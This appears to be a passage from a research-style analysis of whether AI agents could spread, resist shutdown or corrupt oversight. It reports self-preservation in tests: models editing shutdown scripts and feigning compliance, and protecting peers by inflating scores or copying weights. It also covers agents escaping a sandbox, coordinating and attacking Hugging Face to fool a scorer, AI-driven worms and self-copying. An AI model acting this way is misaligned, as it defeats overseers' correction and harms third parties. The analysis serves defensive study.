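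An AI agent could weaken this limit by tailoring its attack to each machine it finds. Suppose ten flaws each affect a random tenth of all machines. A worm that exploits only one flaw can reach 10 per cent of them, and patching that flaw everywhere stops it. A worm that can exploit any of the ten can reach 65 per cent, and patching one flaw everywhere lowers this only to 61 per cent.

Newly published flaws also give a worm new targets. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) gave an AI-driven worm access to public security notices and tested it on three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after its model's training data ended. The worm gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Other people had found and published these flaws, so the result shows that the worm could exploit slow patching, not that it could discover flaws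 itself. But slow patching is common. In 2017, the WannaCry worm hit hundreds of thousands of systems through a flaw that had been patchable for months.

More capable models can find their own way into a network. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated network with stronger security controls and no planted route. They succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and it tested whether they could break in, not whether they could copy themselves. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one with similar ability could appear in the first half of 2027. But it might need far more than a single chip, which would limit how many machines could run it.

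### Instructions that spread between assistants

Researchers have also studied how instructions spread without model weights being copied. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) describes simulated workplaces and households in which each person has an AI assistant with a private memory. The assistants never contact each other, but their users exchange documents. Researchers planted hostile instructions in one document and tracked them as assistants saved them to memory and wrote them into new documents.

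In the larger simulations, the instructions reached 60 to 80 per cent of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, through chains of up to eight. The experiment measured how well the instructions could spread when nobody tried to remove them. Its main version also relied on an attacker's outside server that restored the instructions at each step. Blocking assistants from contacting unapproved servers would disable that version. Without the server, the instructions lost detail each time an assistant summarised or rephrased them.

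*AgentWorm* (2026) gives reproduction numbers of 2.0 to 4.2 for a similar kind of spread, by multiplying five contacts per cycle by success rates of 40 to 84 per cent. These figures include only the new infections an agent causes in one cycle. The paper's projection assumes that operators reset only 5 per cent of infected agents per cycle, so a typical agent stays infected for about 20 cycles. Over the whole infection, the paper's reproduction number is between 21 and 32.

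With a number that high, a little more monitoring would make almost no difference. The paper's equations imply that operators would have to reset at least two-thirds of infected agents every cycle to end the outbreak on the most resistant model, and at least 81 per cent on the most compliant. These figures are projected from laboratory success rates, not measured in an outbreak. They assume that a reset agent is as easy to infect as before, so a fix that made agents immune would work much better than projected.

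### Whether agents can copy themselves

AISI's *RepliBench*, from 2025, divides self-replication into four areas: obtaining weights, obtaining money or compute, installing a copy on new hardware, and keeping access to that hardware. Its 20 sets of tasks run in isolated environments, with simulated banks and cloud companies where possible. On 15 of the 20 sets, the best of the seven models in the first round was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten tries. This standard is generous, since a model with a 7 per cent chance of success on each independent try would meet it. Every model failed to fool a simple identity check with a fake document and a selfie.

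AISI reports that, on 11 of the 20 sets of tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, while two models exceeded 60 per cent by summer 2025. The two models were better at getting money and compute than at installing copies and keeping access. A model with a 60 per cent chance of success in each of the four areas would succeed in all four only 13 per cent of the time, if the chances were independent.

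*RepliBench* tests the component abilities of self-replication separately. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that even a perfect score would not mean that a model could replicate in the real world, or that it would try to without being told. The benchmark's tasks on keeping access also do not show whether a copy would survive active defenders. In one, for example, the model has to build a control system for a network of machines to a fixed specification.

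Air and colleagues at Palisade Research combined the steps by instructing agents to break into a server and install a working copy of a model there. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 81 per cent of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Claude Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 6 per cent. The best open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33 per cent.

In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself through a chain of three servers, in the United States, Finland and India, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each new copy attacked the next server without human help. The time measures how quickly a successful chain can spread, but not how often chains fail. In another set of runs, the larger Qwen model succeeded 19 per cent of the time on the first server, 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third.

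To have a reproduction number above 1, a copy that succeeds on a third of its targets must attack more than three, on average, before it is removed. At a 6 per cent success rate, it must attack about 17. The servers in these tests were easy targets, each with one simple flaw and no other defences. Like *RepliBench*, the study measured models' ability to replicate, without measuring their inclination to do so or including defenders. Models refused many times, including 77 times in 124 runs for the larger Qwen model, but these refusals provide limited reassurance because anyone can train them out of an open-weight model.

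### A week of an AI-driven worm

Guan and colleagues let their worm spread for longer, in fifteen runs of seven days each. They built it around an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one chip, and released it into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including servers, Windows systems and small connected devices.

On average, the worm gained administrator access to 23.1 of the network's 33 machines and installed working copies on 20.4, or 61.8 per cent. (The paper also says the worm broke into 73.8 per cent of the network, but 23.1 out of 33 is 70 per cent.) Some lines of copies reached seven generations. Only 44 per cent of attempts to exploit a flaw worked, but when one copy failed on a machine, another could try again.

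The conditions favoured the worm. Every machine had at least one planted flaw and could reach all the others, there was no antivirus software, and nobody tried to remove the copies. The researchers designed the worm to spread but left out features that would help it hide. The experiment therefore tested whether the worm could spread, but not whether it would do so without being designed to, or whether it could persist against active defenders. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) accordingly treats the experiment as stronger evidence that such a worm can adapt than that it can operate unnoticed.

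Because no copies were removed, the runs provide only one of the two quantities needed to calculate the reproduction number, the rate at which copies start new ones. The worm took about five days to reach half the network. If that means copies on about 16 or 17 machines, each copy started about 0.36 new ones a day on average over that period, counting the copy on the attacker's machine. Over the last two days the rate was only about 0.10. The worm spread at a roughly steady pace at first and then slowed, but it would have sped up if each copy had kept reproducing at the same rate. The most likely reason is that a network of 33 machines soon runs short of easy targets.

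| Case | New copies per copy per day | How long a copy must last |
|---|---|---|
| Opening example | 0.2 | 5 days |
| AI worm, first five days | 0.36 | 2.8 days |
| AI worm, last two days | 0.10 | 10 days |
| AI worm's early rate if only one machine in ten had a usable flaw | 0.036 | 28 days |

The last row assumes that the worm spends as long on a secure machine as on a vulnerable one, though it might give up sooner or take longer. Either way, most real networks would be much harder to spread through than this one, and a worm that needs days to spread gives defenders more time to respond than WannaCry did. Guan and colleagues expect defenders to have less time as models get faster and better at writing code, since coding errors caused most of their worm's failures.

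Seizing the attacker's computer probably wouldn't stop the worm, because copies on machines without a suitable chip send their model queries to hijacked machines that have one. The main runs didn't fully test this, because every copy used a model running on a shared pool of chips. In a separate test, the worm set up its own model on a new machine and launched a working copy in 22 of 32 attempts.

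The worm might also become harder to remove as it grows, since copies share stolen passwords and can reinfect cleaned machines. But it does not hide its traffic, and more copies produce more traffic. The *Compositional Threat Analysis* also notes that dividing up networks, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and patching would still block the routes by which the worm spreads. Dividing a network helps even if nobody detects the worm, because each copy then has fewer machines to attack.

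### Whether agents would copy themselves unasked

The ability to self-replicate matters less if agents rarely use it. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied how inclined 21 models were to copy themselves. In one setting, they asked agents to keep an online service responding within 50 milliseconds as demand rose. The agents had permission to manage the group of machines running the service. Copying themselves was a sensible solution, but nobody told them to do it.

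The job needed two new copies in each trial. Over ten trials, Claude Sonnet 4 made exactly the 20 required, while Qwen-2.5-72b-instruct made 66 and exceeded the requirement every time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the models had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication under pressure. In another setting, that pressure included a threat of termination.

In the results on rising demand, the agents used a standard command to add capacity on machines they were allowed to manage, and any administrator could have removed the extra copies. "Uncontrolled" is therefore too strong a word for this behavior, which is closer to wastefulness than escape. The results are not evidence about whether copies could persist when defenders try to remove them.

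In a more worrying variation on the experiment, the researchers forbade the agents to use the cluster's resources, a rule that conflicted with the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then stopped copying, but Claude Sonnet 4 still made copies in all ten trials. A model may therefore copy itself despite a ban, even if it never makes too many copies when copying is allowed.

Newer evidence concerns attacks rather than copying. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes fully simulated tests in which the model, with its protective filters off, was told only to complete a security evaluation. The model attacked targets outside the evaluation more often than earlier OpenAI models did, and sometimes created false identities to deceive software developers. A supply-chain attack compromises software that other people install, so it can reach many machines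 at once. The model showed an inclination to break rules while pursuing a task, which could lead it to copy itself if copies helped.

### Could a swarm take over the internet?

Amodei (2026) based his botnet warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier* on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers, although nobody had asked them to attack the company. The damage was small, but Amodei worried about a more capable future swarm with "a similar level of *misalignment*". His six-to-twelve-month range runs from March to September 2027. He did not estimate how fast such a swarm would spread or how long its parts would survive.

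Several security specialists rejected the idea. Sabin reports that Greg Notch of the security company Expel called it "far-fetched" and said such scenarios skip the steps between concept and reality. Numa Dhamani of iVerify, another security company, argued that the internet's many separate networks and technologies make a single takeover nearly impossible, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice.

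In ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026), Vishal Misra of Columbia University blames extremely lax security around the test environment for the incident, and Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne calls the break-in negligence. They may well be right, but their criticism concerns how agents get out. Better test environments would reduce the number of escapes without changing the reproduction number of agents that had already escaped.

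Growing a millionfold takes only about 20 doublings. If copies last six days on average, that would take nearly 14 months with a reproduction number of 1.2 and less than six months with 1.5. The harder part would be keeping the reproduction number that high, because a swarm would first use up the machines that are easiest to take over, and its growth would give defenders more reason to patch and disconnect the others. With a reproduction number of 1.5, cutting the average life of a copy from six days to four would stop the growth.

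Dhamani's point about variety applies well to a worm that depends on one flaw, but less well to one that adapts. Guan and colleagues' worm spread across Linux, Windows and small devices. However, they had made every machine vulnerable, so the experiment is little evidence that a worm could take over mostly secure networks.

Their worm also weakens Rob T. Lee's argument that the cost of models and compute would limit spread. It ran on stolen computing, and machines too weak to run a model could still carry copies. An agent could also write an ordinary worm that needs no model once it is running. Sabin mentions researchers who used AI to help build a worm that could spread between WeChat accounts without victims clicking on anything. But such a worm has a fixed method, so patching can again leave it without targets.

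Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel thinks persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, because compromising a few widely used software providers would have a global impact. In that case, the average number of successors per copy could be misleading. Suppose one copy in a thousand compromises a supplier whose update infects 2,000 machines, and the other 999 leave no successors. The reproduction number is 2, even though almost every copy fails. Observers could watch hundreds of escaped agents die out and wrongly conclude that the danger was small. But defenders could also bring the number below 1 by protecting a handful of suppliers.

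On this evidence, Notch is right that nobody has shown how a swarm would take over the entire internet. A smaller, lasting population is more plausible, since it needs only enough poorly defended machines to keep its reproduction number at 1. Whether current agents could sustain one depends mainly on how long copies survive when people are trying to remove them, which none of these studies measured. Repeating Guan and colleagues' experiment on a network with ordinary defences and an active security team would give a first estimate of that survival time.

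## Checking whether shutdown gets harder the longer a system runs

The reproduction numbers in the last section were calculated with the same constant chance of removal for every copy. If removal slows down the longer agents run, a population that should die out according to those numbers might survive.

There is a feedback only if surviving one shutdown attempt makes the next one less likely to work. An agent that ignores one shutdown order and obeys the next has only delayed its shutdown. Later attempts can be less likely to work because defenders remove the easiest copies first and are left with the hardest. This can also happen with a system that never resists, if people come to rely on it so heavily that switching it off would be too disruptive.

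### Selection among copies

Suppose 1,000 copies are running outside human control, 900 of them easy to remove and 100 hard. Each week, defenders remove 50 per cent of the easy copies that remain and 5 per cent of the hard ones. In the first week they remove 455 copies, or 45.5 per cent of the total. After eight weeks about 70 copies remain, 95 per cent of them hard, and the weekly removal rate has fallen to about 7 per cent. Someone who expected the first week's rate to continue would have predicted about 8 remaining copies.

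The remaining copies were harder to remove on average because the easy ones were removed first, not because any individual copy became harder to remove during those weeks. The clean-up takes longer than it first seemed, but selection alone doesn't make the population self-sustaining. Without new copies, the last 70 halve about every 14 weeks.

Copying can let the population recover if new copies inherit whatever made their parents hard to remove. Suppose each copy that survives a week starts an average of 0.1 new copies of its own kind. Easy-to-remove copies then have a reproduction number of 0.1, and hard-to-remove copies have one of 1.9. The population drops to about 150 by the eighth week, which would look like success. It then grows again and is back at 1,000 a year after the start, when nearly all the copies are hard to remove.

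If hardness isn't inherited, nine out of ten new copies are easy to shut down, whichever copy they came from. The whole population then has a reproduction number of 0.28 and dies out. An assessor who counted the average number of successors per copy in the original population would get 0.28 whether or not hardness is inherited. To find out whether it is, the assessor would have to check whether the successors of long-lived copies are long-lived too.

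Some traits are more heritable than others. A copy might last for months because it runs on a server that nobody checks. A successor on another machine inherits the copy's weights, instructions and memory, but not that advantage. The self-renting video servers described earlier also passed on their cash reserves to their successors, with small random changes.

Copies of one model can also come to differ because agents rewrite their own instructions. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, studied agents built with OpenClaw, software that keeps an agent's core instructions in a text file the agent can edit. Some agents rewrote the file after reading Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. When the researchers gave one rewritten file to four models, all four fell for fewer hidden malicious instructions, with the rate for Qwen3-32B dropping from 53 to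 33 per cent. The forum contained an unusual amount of discussion about security, which may explain the improvement. The test did not cover shutdown, but it suggests a way for copies of the same model to acquire differences that they could pass on.

### Tests of whether models resist shutdown

A copy could also be hard to remove because it resists shutdown. Palisade Research, which also ran the three-country copying demonstration, tested whether models would do this. It gave them a series of simple maths problems and, partway through, a notice that their computer was about to shut down. Some models edited or disabled the shutdown script so that they could finish the problems. OpenAI's o3 did so in 79 of the first 100 runs, according to Palisade's July 2025 account, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*.

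Telling models to "allow yourself to be shut down" greatly reduced this behaviour, but a clearer instruction did not always end it. Codex-mini, another OpenAI model, still prevented shutdown in 47 per cent of runs when Palisade told it to allow shutdown even with the task unfinished, up from 12 per cent in an earlier round with a vaguer instruction. Palisade had changed the set-up between the rounds, and the change with the largest effect was moving the instruction from the user's message to the developer's standing instructions. OpenAI trains its models to prioritise the developer's instructions, so the move should have made them more likely to obey, but Palisade found the opposite and could not explain why.

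Google DeepMind's interpretability team replied in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity* (2025) that the models were trying to finish their task and that it was unclear to them which instruction took priority. The team built a similar test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the model's reasoning. When the model did not comply, its reasoning mentioned needing to complete the task or save its progress, and often the possibility that getting round the shutdown was the real puzzle. When the team told it that allowing shutdown took precedence over everything else, it complied in all 1,000 runs. It still complied every time when the team added that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model.

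The table combines these results with the rates from Palisade's first round in May 2025, which come from TechRepublic's *These AI Models From OpenAI Defy Shutdown Commands, Sabotage Scripts* and Xataka On's *OpenAI Just Demonstrated That AI Systems No Longer Obey Unconditionally*. DeepMind counted any response other than immediate compliance as a failure, including looking around the file system first, so its percentages are not comparable with Palisade's.

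| Test | Instruction about shutdown | Model | Failed to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade, May 2025 | None | o3 | 79% |
| Palisade, May 2025 | None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9% |
| Palisade, May 2025 | None | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3% |
| Palisade, May 2025 | Allow it | codex-mini | 12% |
| Palisade, May 2025 | Allow it | o3 | 7% |
| Palisade, May 2025 | Allow it | o4-mini | 1% |
| Palisade, July 2025 | Allow it, even with the task unfinished | codex-mini | 47% |
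| DeepMind, 2025 | None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% |
| DeepMind, 2025 | Allow it | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% |
| DeepMind, 2025 | Allow it, above all other instructions | Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, o4-mini | 0% |

DeepMind's result is good evidence that these models had no strong drive to survive for its own sake. Palisade had also mostly doubted that such a drive explained the resistance it saw, although the models it tested resisted more often when told they would never run again. But one commenter on the DeepMind post argued that staying on for the sake of a task, as Omohundro's chess-playing robot would, is exactly the reasoning that worries people. A member of the DeepMind team answered that the problem is much easier to solve if a plain instruction can override that reasoning.

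Resistance to shutdown is more likely to persist if an agent's reason to resist doesn't run out. In DeepMind's test, all three models always shut down when the order came after the last maths problem. But a job such as keeping a website online has no last problem, so an agent working on it always has something unfinished. Also, zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. At that rate, 3,000 out of a million agents would keep running, and selection would act on those agents.

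### Does one refusal make the next shutdown harder?

If each shutdown order has an independent 7 per cent chance of failing, repeating the order would be enough. Of 1,000 copies of o3, about 70 would still be running after one order and 5 after two, and there would probably be none after three. A 7 per cent failure rate doesn't mean that 7 copies in every 100 would keep running however many times the order was repeated.

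But the models that resisted in Palisade's tests had tampered with the shutdown script. A second order that used the same script would presumably fail too, so those 70 copies would keep running until someone repaired the script or used another method. This is an inference, because the tests measured only one shutdown attempt per run.

*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on how agents resist. In its 142 scenarios, a simulated person gives an agent a decision about itself, such as whether to shut down or hand its work to a replacement. Across 15 models and 6,944 runs, agents tried to avoid or delay the outcome in 26.4 per cent of runs. The rate ranged from 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In 70 per cent of the cases where agents resisted, the step the person needed never happened.

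Much of this behaviour would not make a second shutdown attempt harder. Claude Haiku 5.5 showed it in 61 per cent of its runs, nearly as often as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but in 43 per cent of those runs it handed the decision back to the person, who could then order the shutdown. Gemini 3.1 Pro acted directly on the shutdown mechanism, for example by cancelling a scheduled job, in 46 per cent of the runs where it showed the behaviour, or about 29 per cent of all its runs.

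False compliance could matter as much as sabotage. In 43 per cent of the self-preservation cases, the agent appeared to comply in the conversation but never took the step it had promised or claimed to have taken. A person who read only the conversation would have no reason to try again. The simulated person in these scenarios stays silent after handing over the decision, so the study doesn't measure how often an agent would comply if someone checked and insisted.

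It does suggest ways to make the first attempt more likely to work. When the agent had to carry out the step itself, it resisted in 30 per cent of runs and blocked the outcome in 82 per cent of those, or about a quarter of all runs. When the step was due to happen automatically unless the agent interfered, the agent resisted slightly more often, in 35 per cent of runs, but succeeded less than half the time. Lowering the stakes from permanent deletion to restriction also cut blocked outcomes from 24 to 12 per cent.

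If agents protect each other, removal could get harder as their number grows. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, Potter, Crispino and colleagues (2026) told models about past dealings with another AI and then gave them tasks that would lead to its shutdown. All eight models sometimes protected the other AI without being asked, by inflating its test scores, switching off the shutdown process or copying its weights to another server. The rate of protection reached 99 per cent in some conditions. Models also protected themselves more when another AI was present.

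*Peer preservation in LLMs* (2026), a replication, confirmed that five models favour AIs with a record of good cooperation, but not the size of the effect. For one model, the rates differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points. The models also protected human employees from dismissal about as much as AIs from shutdown, so the behaviour looks more like a general reluctance to harm a colleague than loyalty to other machines. This reluctance would still slow shutdowns if a company used one agent to shut down another.

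### What the tests say about behaviour outside the laboratory

The tests show that current models can resist shutdown without being told to, and that small changes in wording can change the rate enormously. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis of ways to interrupt AI agents, notes that no real-world base rates exist. It cites a benchmark of realistic, harmless situations in which resisting shutdown was among the least frequent misaligned motives, at roughly 16 per cent. It also argues that even a firm instruction to allow shutdown is only one more consideration for the model to weigh.

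*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. It rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real deployments.

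The behaviour also occurs in a more realistic setting. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* (2026), a language model controlled a robot dog patrolling a room with a large red shutdown button. After seeing a person press the button, the model sometimes prevented the shutdown, for instance by changing the code that handled it. This happened in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions made it less common but did not eliminate it in simulation. Suspicion of being tested does not seem to explain the *SurvAIval* results either, since telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered the rate only from 68 to 60 per cent.

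One observation comes from outside a planned experiment. According to the peer-preservation replication, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 had set up a message board without permission and took unauthorised actions to help one another. This is evidence that escaped agents cooperated, but not that they resisted removal.

### Shutting down the same service again and again

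The test closest to repeated removal comes from Liu and colleagues (February 2026). Each agent provided a service on a cluster, a group of machines managed together, and had instructions to keep the service continuously available. An automated process then kept reducing the number of running instances to free up resources. An agent could start more instances in its existing deployment, but the process would remove those too. To keep the service available, the agent had to create a separate deployment that the process wasn't shrinking.

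Most of the 21 model variants started new instances, but 14 never created a working separate deployment, which was the lasting solution. Mistral Small 3.1 added instances in every trial, but only where the process was removing them. Gemini 2.5 Flash created the most surplus instances but found the lasting solution only 20 per cent of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet found it most often, at 70 per cent, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 50 per cent.

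Liu and colleagues' test provides little evidence that the agents would resist a person who wanted to shut them down, although the paper describes success as escape from a threat to the agent's existence. As in the earlier test on rising demand, the agents were doing their job on machines that an administrator controlled. The test is better evidence about ability, but that evidence is dated because all 21 variants came from models released by mid-2025.

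Because the models differ in how often they succeed, repeated clean-ups could select for the more capable ones. Suppose 1,000 agents are spread evenly across the 21 variants, and each clean-up removes every agent that fails to set up a new separate deployment. Each agent has the same chance of success every time. The rates from the test imply that 119 agents survive the first clean-up, 55 the second and 29 the third. The share removed falls from 88 per cent to 54 and then 47. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which started as 5 per cent of the agents, makes up 56 per cent of those left after the third clean-up.

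The published rates are all multiples of 10 per cent, which suggests about ten trials per model, so these figures are rough. This variety would exist on an open network where people release agents built from many models, but not at a company that runs only one model.

### Dependence on a system that never resists

A system can also become hard to shut down because the people who used to do its work leave and are not replaced. Suppose an insurer has 100 people assessing claims. It gives the work to an AI system and stops replacing the fifth of its assessors who leave each year, so 80 remain after one year and 33 after five. If the insurer has to switch the system off, it can hire and train five people a month until it is back to 100.

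After one year, hiring takes four months, and the insurer loses 40 person-months of work in the meantime. After five years, hiring takes more than 13 months, and the insurer loses about 450 person-months. The number of missing staff has a little more than tripled, but the lost work is eleven times as large because replacing more people also takes longer.

Suppose the insurer discovers a fault that will cause losses equivalent to 200 person-months of work if the system stays on. The insurer would switch the system off if it had been running for one year, but after five years it would accept the fault, even though the off switch still works and the system has done nothing to protect itself.

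Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this kind of reasoning to whole societies. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures shape people's lives, and at present they serve people's interests fairly well, though nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and buying, and partly because these systems need human work and thought to function.
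3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both forms of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. A loss of influence in one system spreads to the others, because money buys political influence and political influence brings in money.
6. If this continues, people can no longer direct resources or affect outcomes, and eventually may not be able to meet their basic needs.

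The argument depends mostly on the second step. A government funded by income tax needs productive citizens, and an army that recruits from the population may refuse to fire on it. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they need them less. A state that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would need them even less. Past systems that treated people terribly still depended on human labour, which limited how bad they could become and how long they could last.

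In this argument, loss of control can happen without anyone wanting it. A firm that keeps people closely involved in every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a government may fear falling behind its rivals. Each AI system may do exactly what its owner asks. The shift to AI also reinforces itself before AI can do the work. If students and employers expect AI to take over a profession, they invest less in learning it, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes AI more necessary. Companies that profit from the shift have the motive and the money to defend it, as the tobacco industry defended its products for decades.

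Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to correct another only moves the problem. If the state taxed AI profits and shared them out, people living on those payments would lose the leverage that taxpayers have, while the state would gain leverage over them.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the mechanisms proposed in gradual scenarios and points out that these scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI alongside a gradual loss of human influence. This criticism is fair for any version that treats the end point as inevitable. A serious failure could make people withdraw AI from a task, which would be a balancing feedback. The argument from mutual reinforcement explains why such corrections might weaken, but doesn't show that they would become too weak to work.

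Reliance on a technology also differs from losing control of it. Cities can't function without electricity, yet governments still regulate power companies. An insurer may depend on AI to handle claims, but if it can switch to a competing system within a day, it doesn't depend on any one system and can still remove a faulty one. Dependence becomes a loss of control when people want to correct or stop a system and no longer can. Competition between suppliers makes that less likely for a single product, but it doesn't help if all the products share a fault or if the problem is AI's role as a whole.

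Kulveit and colleagues note that labour's share of US income has stayed near 60 per cent for over a century. The decline they describe had therefore not appeared in this measure when they wrote, but this is weak evidence about the future because AI could not yet do much of the work. They suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision.

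Those figures would measure adoption, which is not quite the same as dependence. A hospital could use AI for most of its scheduling and still have staff who could take over within hours. A better measure of dependence is how long it would take to resume the work without the system, and how much would go wrong in the meantime.

A 2026 experiment shows how dependence and resistance could combine. When Zhang, Li and colleagues asked a coding agent to uninstall itself and delete its memory, it resisted in 10 per cent of runs. When the memory also held the only copy of a free clinic's notes, it resisted in 54 per cent. Most people would want an agent to hesitate in that case, at least long enough to save the notes. But this also means that a well-meaning agent has more reasons to stay on as people store more in the system.

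Dependence on an AI system could also affect decisions about replacing it. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave models the same comparison between two AI systems twice, once in the role of the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. A biased model recommends keeping the current system when it plays that system, and replacing it when it plays the replacement. According to Zhang, Li and colleagues, this bias was strongest when the replacement was only slightly better. An organisation that had lost its own experts might ask the current system whether to replace it, and so turn down one small improvement after another.

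### The three questions, and what would interrupt each route

Selection does not produce more copies, so it can sustain a population only together with copying. If the copies that are hard to remove have a reproduction number above 1, they persist after new escapes stop. Removal gets harder over time, but not necessarily as the population grows. In the first example, it was hardest when only 70 copies were left, which is also when defenders would be most tempted to conclude that they had succeeded and stop.

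To interrupt selection, defenders have to concentrate on the copies that survive removal. In the example with copying, removing easy copies faster would not change the eventual outcome, but raising the removal rate for hard copies from 5 per cent to just over 9 per cent a week would stop their growth. Using different methods at the same time also helps. If a tenth of the copies can evade a network scan and a tenth can evade a freeze on payments, and the two abilities are unrelated, only 10 copies in 1,000 can evade both. Applying the methods one after the other gives the copies that evade the scan time to multiply before the freeze begins.

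Dependence reinforces itself, for the reason given earlier for passive loss of control. It can also outlast its cause. If the AI system stopped being cheaper than staff in the insurer's fifth year, the insurer would still be 67 assessors short. Dependence also gets harder to reverse as it grows, and the cost of reversing it rises faster than the number of jobs lost.

Keeping an alternative ready helps against dependence, whereas finding and deleting copies doesn't, because everyone already knows where the system is. If the insurer kept at least 60 trained assessors, switching off would never take more than 160 person-months, so it would always be worth doing to avoid a fault that would take 200. But the insurer would be paying 60 salaries that competitors could avoid, so firms might keep enough staff only if a regulator required all of them to.

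A regular drill would also show whether dependence was growing. The insurer could turn the system off for one day each year and measure how much of the normal work its staff completed. A fall from 80 per cent to 33 per cent over four years would be a clear warning, well before anyone urgently needed to turn the system off.

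## Checking whether AI systems could corrupt the oversight meant to catch them

People shut down an agent only if they know it is doing something wrong. They mostly learn this from records, such as logs of its actions, its written reasoning and its test results. If an agent made those records false or incomplete, nobody would order a shutdown, and the agent could keep misbehaving without having to resist one.

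Two feedbacks could follow. In the first, false or missing records let misbehaviour go uncorrected, and the uncorrected agents then falsify more records. The second works through training. AI companies use existing models to produce training data for new models and to test and monitor them. A model with an aim its developers don't want might pass that aim to its successor, which would then help train and oversee the next model.

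### When false records protect each other

Reviewers often find a false record by comparing it with other records, which works only if most of the others are true. Suppose each false record shields agents that create an average of 0.3 more false records a week. Suppose also that reviewers correct half of the false records each week when all the records they use for comparison are accurate, and proportionately fewer when some are not.

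If 1 per cent of the records are false, reviewers correct 49.5 per cent of the false ones each week and agents add new ones equal to 30 per cent, so the number of false records falls by about a fifth a week. If half of the records are false, reviewers correct only 25 per cent of the false ones, and the number grows. The number shrinks when less than 40 per cent of the records are false and grows when more are. A trickle of falsification would never reach that threshold, but a single break-in that let agents alter most of a log might.

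Making the reviewers a fifth more effective only raises the dividing line from 40 to 50 per cent. Adding a second log that agents can't write to helps much more, because reviewers can then correct half of the false records every week, however many there are, so they always die out.

Nobody has measured these rates for real agents. The most detailed evidence on the first feedback comes from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

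### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, where an agent has to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a secret string called the flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened instead. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

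The trouble started with tasks that may have no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

On the evening of July 8, an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for help in a software repository that all the agents could reach. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted nearly 1,200 messages there. The next morning, an agent with the same task and a much larger budget took over the first agent's notes and began assigning work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on this improvised message board.

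Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also concluded from the paper describing the benchmark that an automated scorer would read the transcript of their work and fail them if they hadn't used the intended flaw. They spent most of their later effort looking for ways to fool this scorer.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and it classified 97 as showing an interest in the scorer. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check transcripts, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the flags they had already calculated.

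On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet, and by the following afternoon agents were running their own commands on the company's servers. Over 90 per cent of the agents that had been active on the board took part. Early on July 12 a large share of them stopped running at the same time, including all eleven that the investigators picked out as the main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but think some outside process probably ended the runs. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13, a week before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible.

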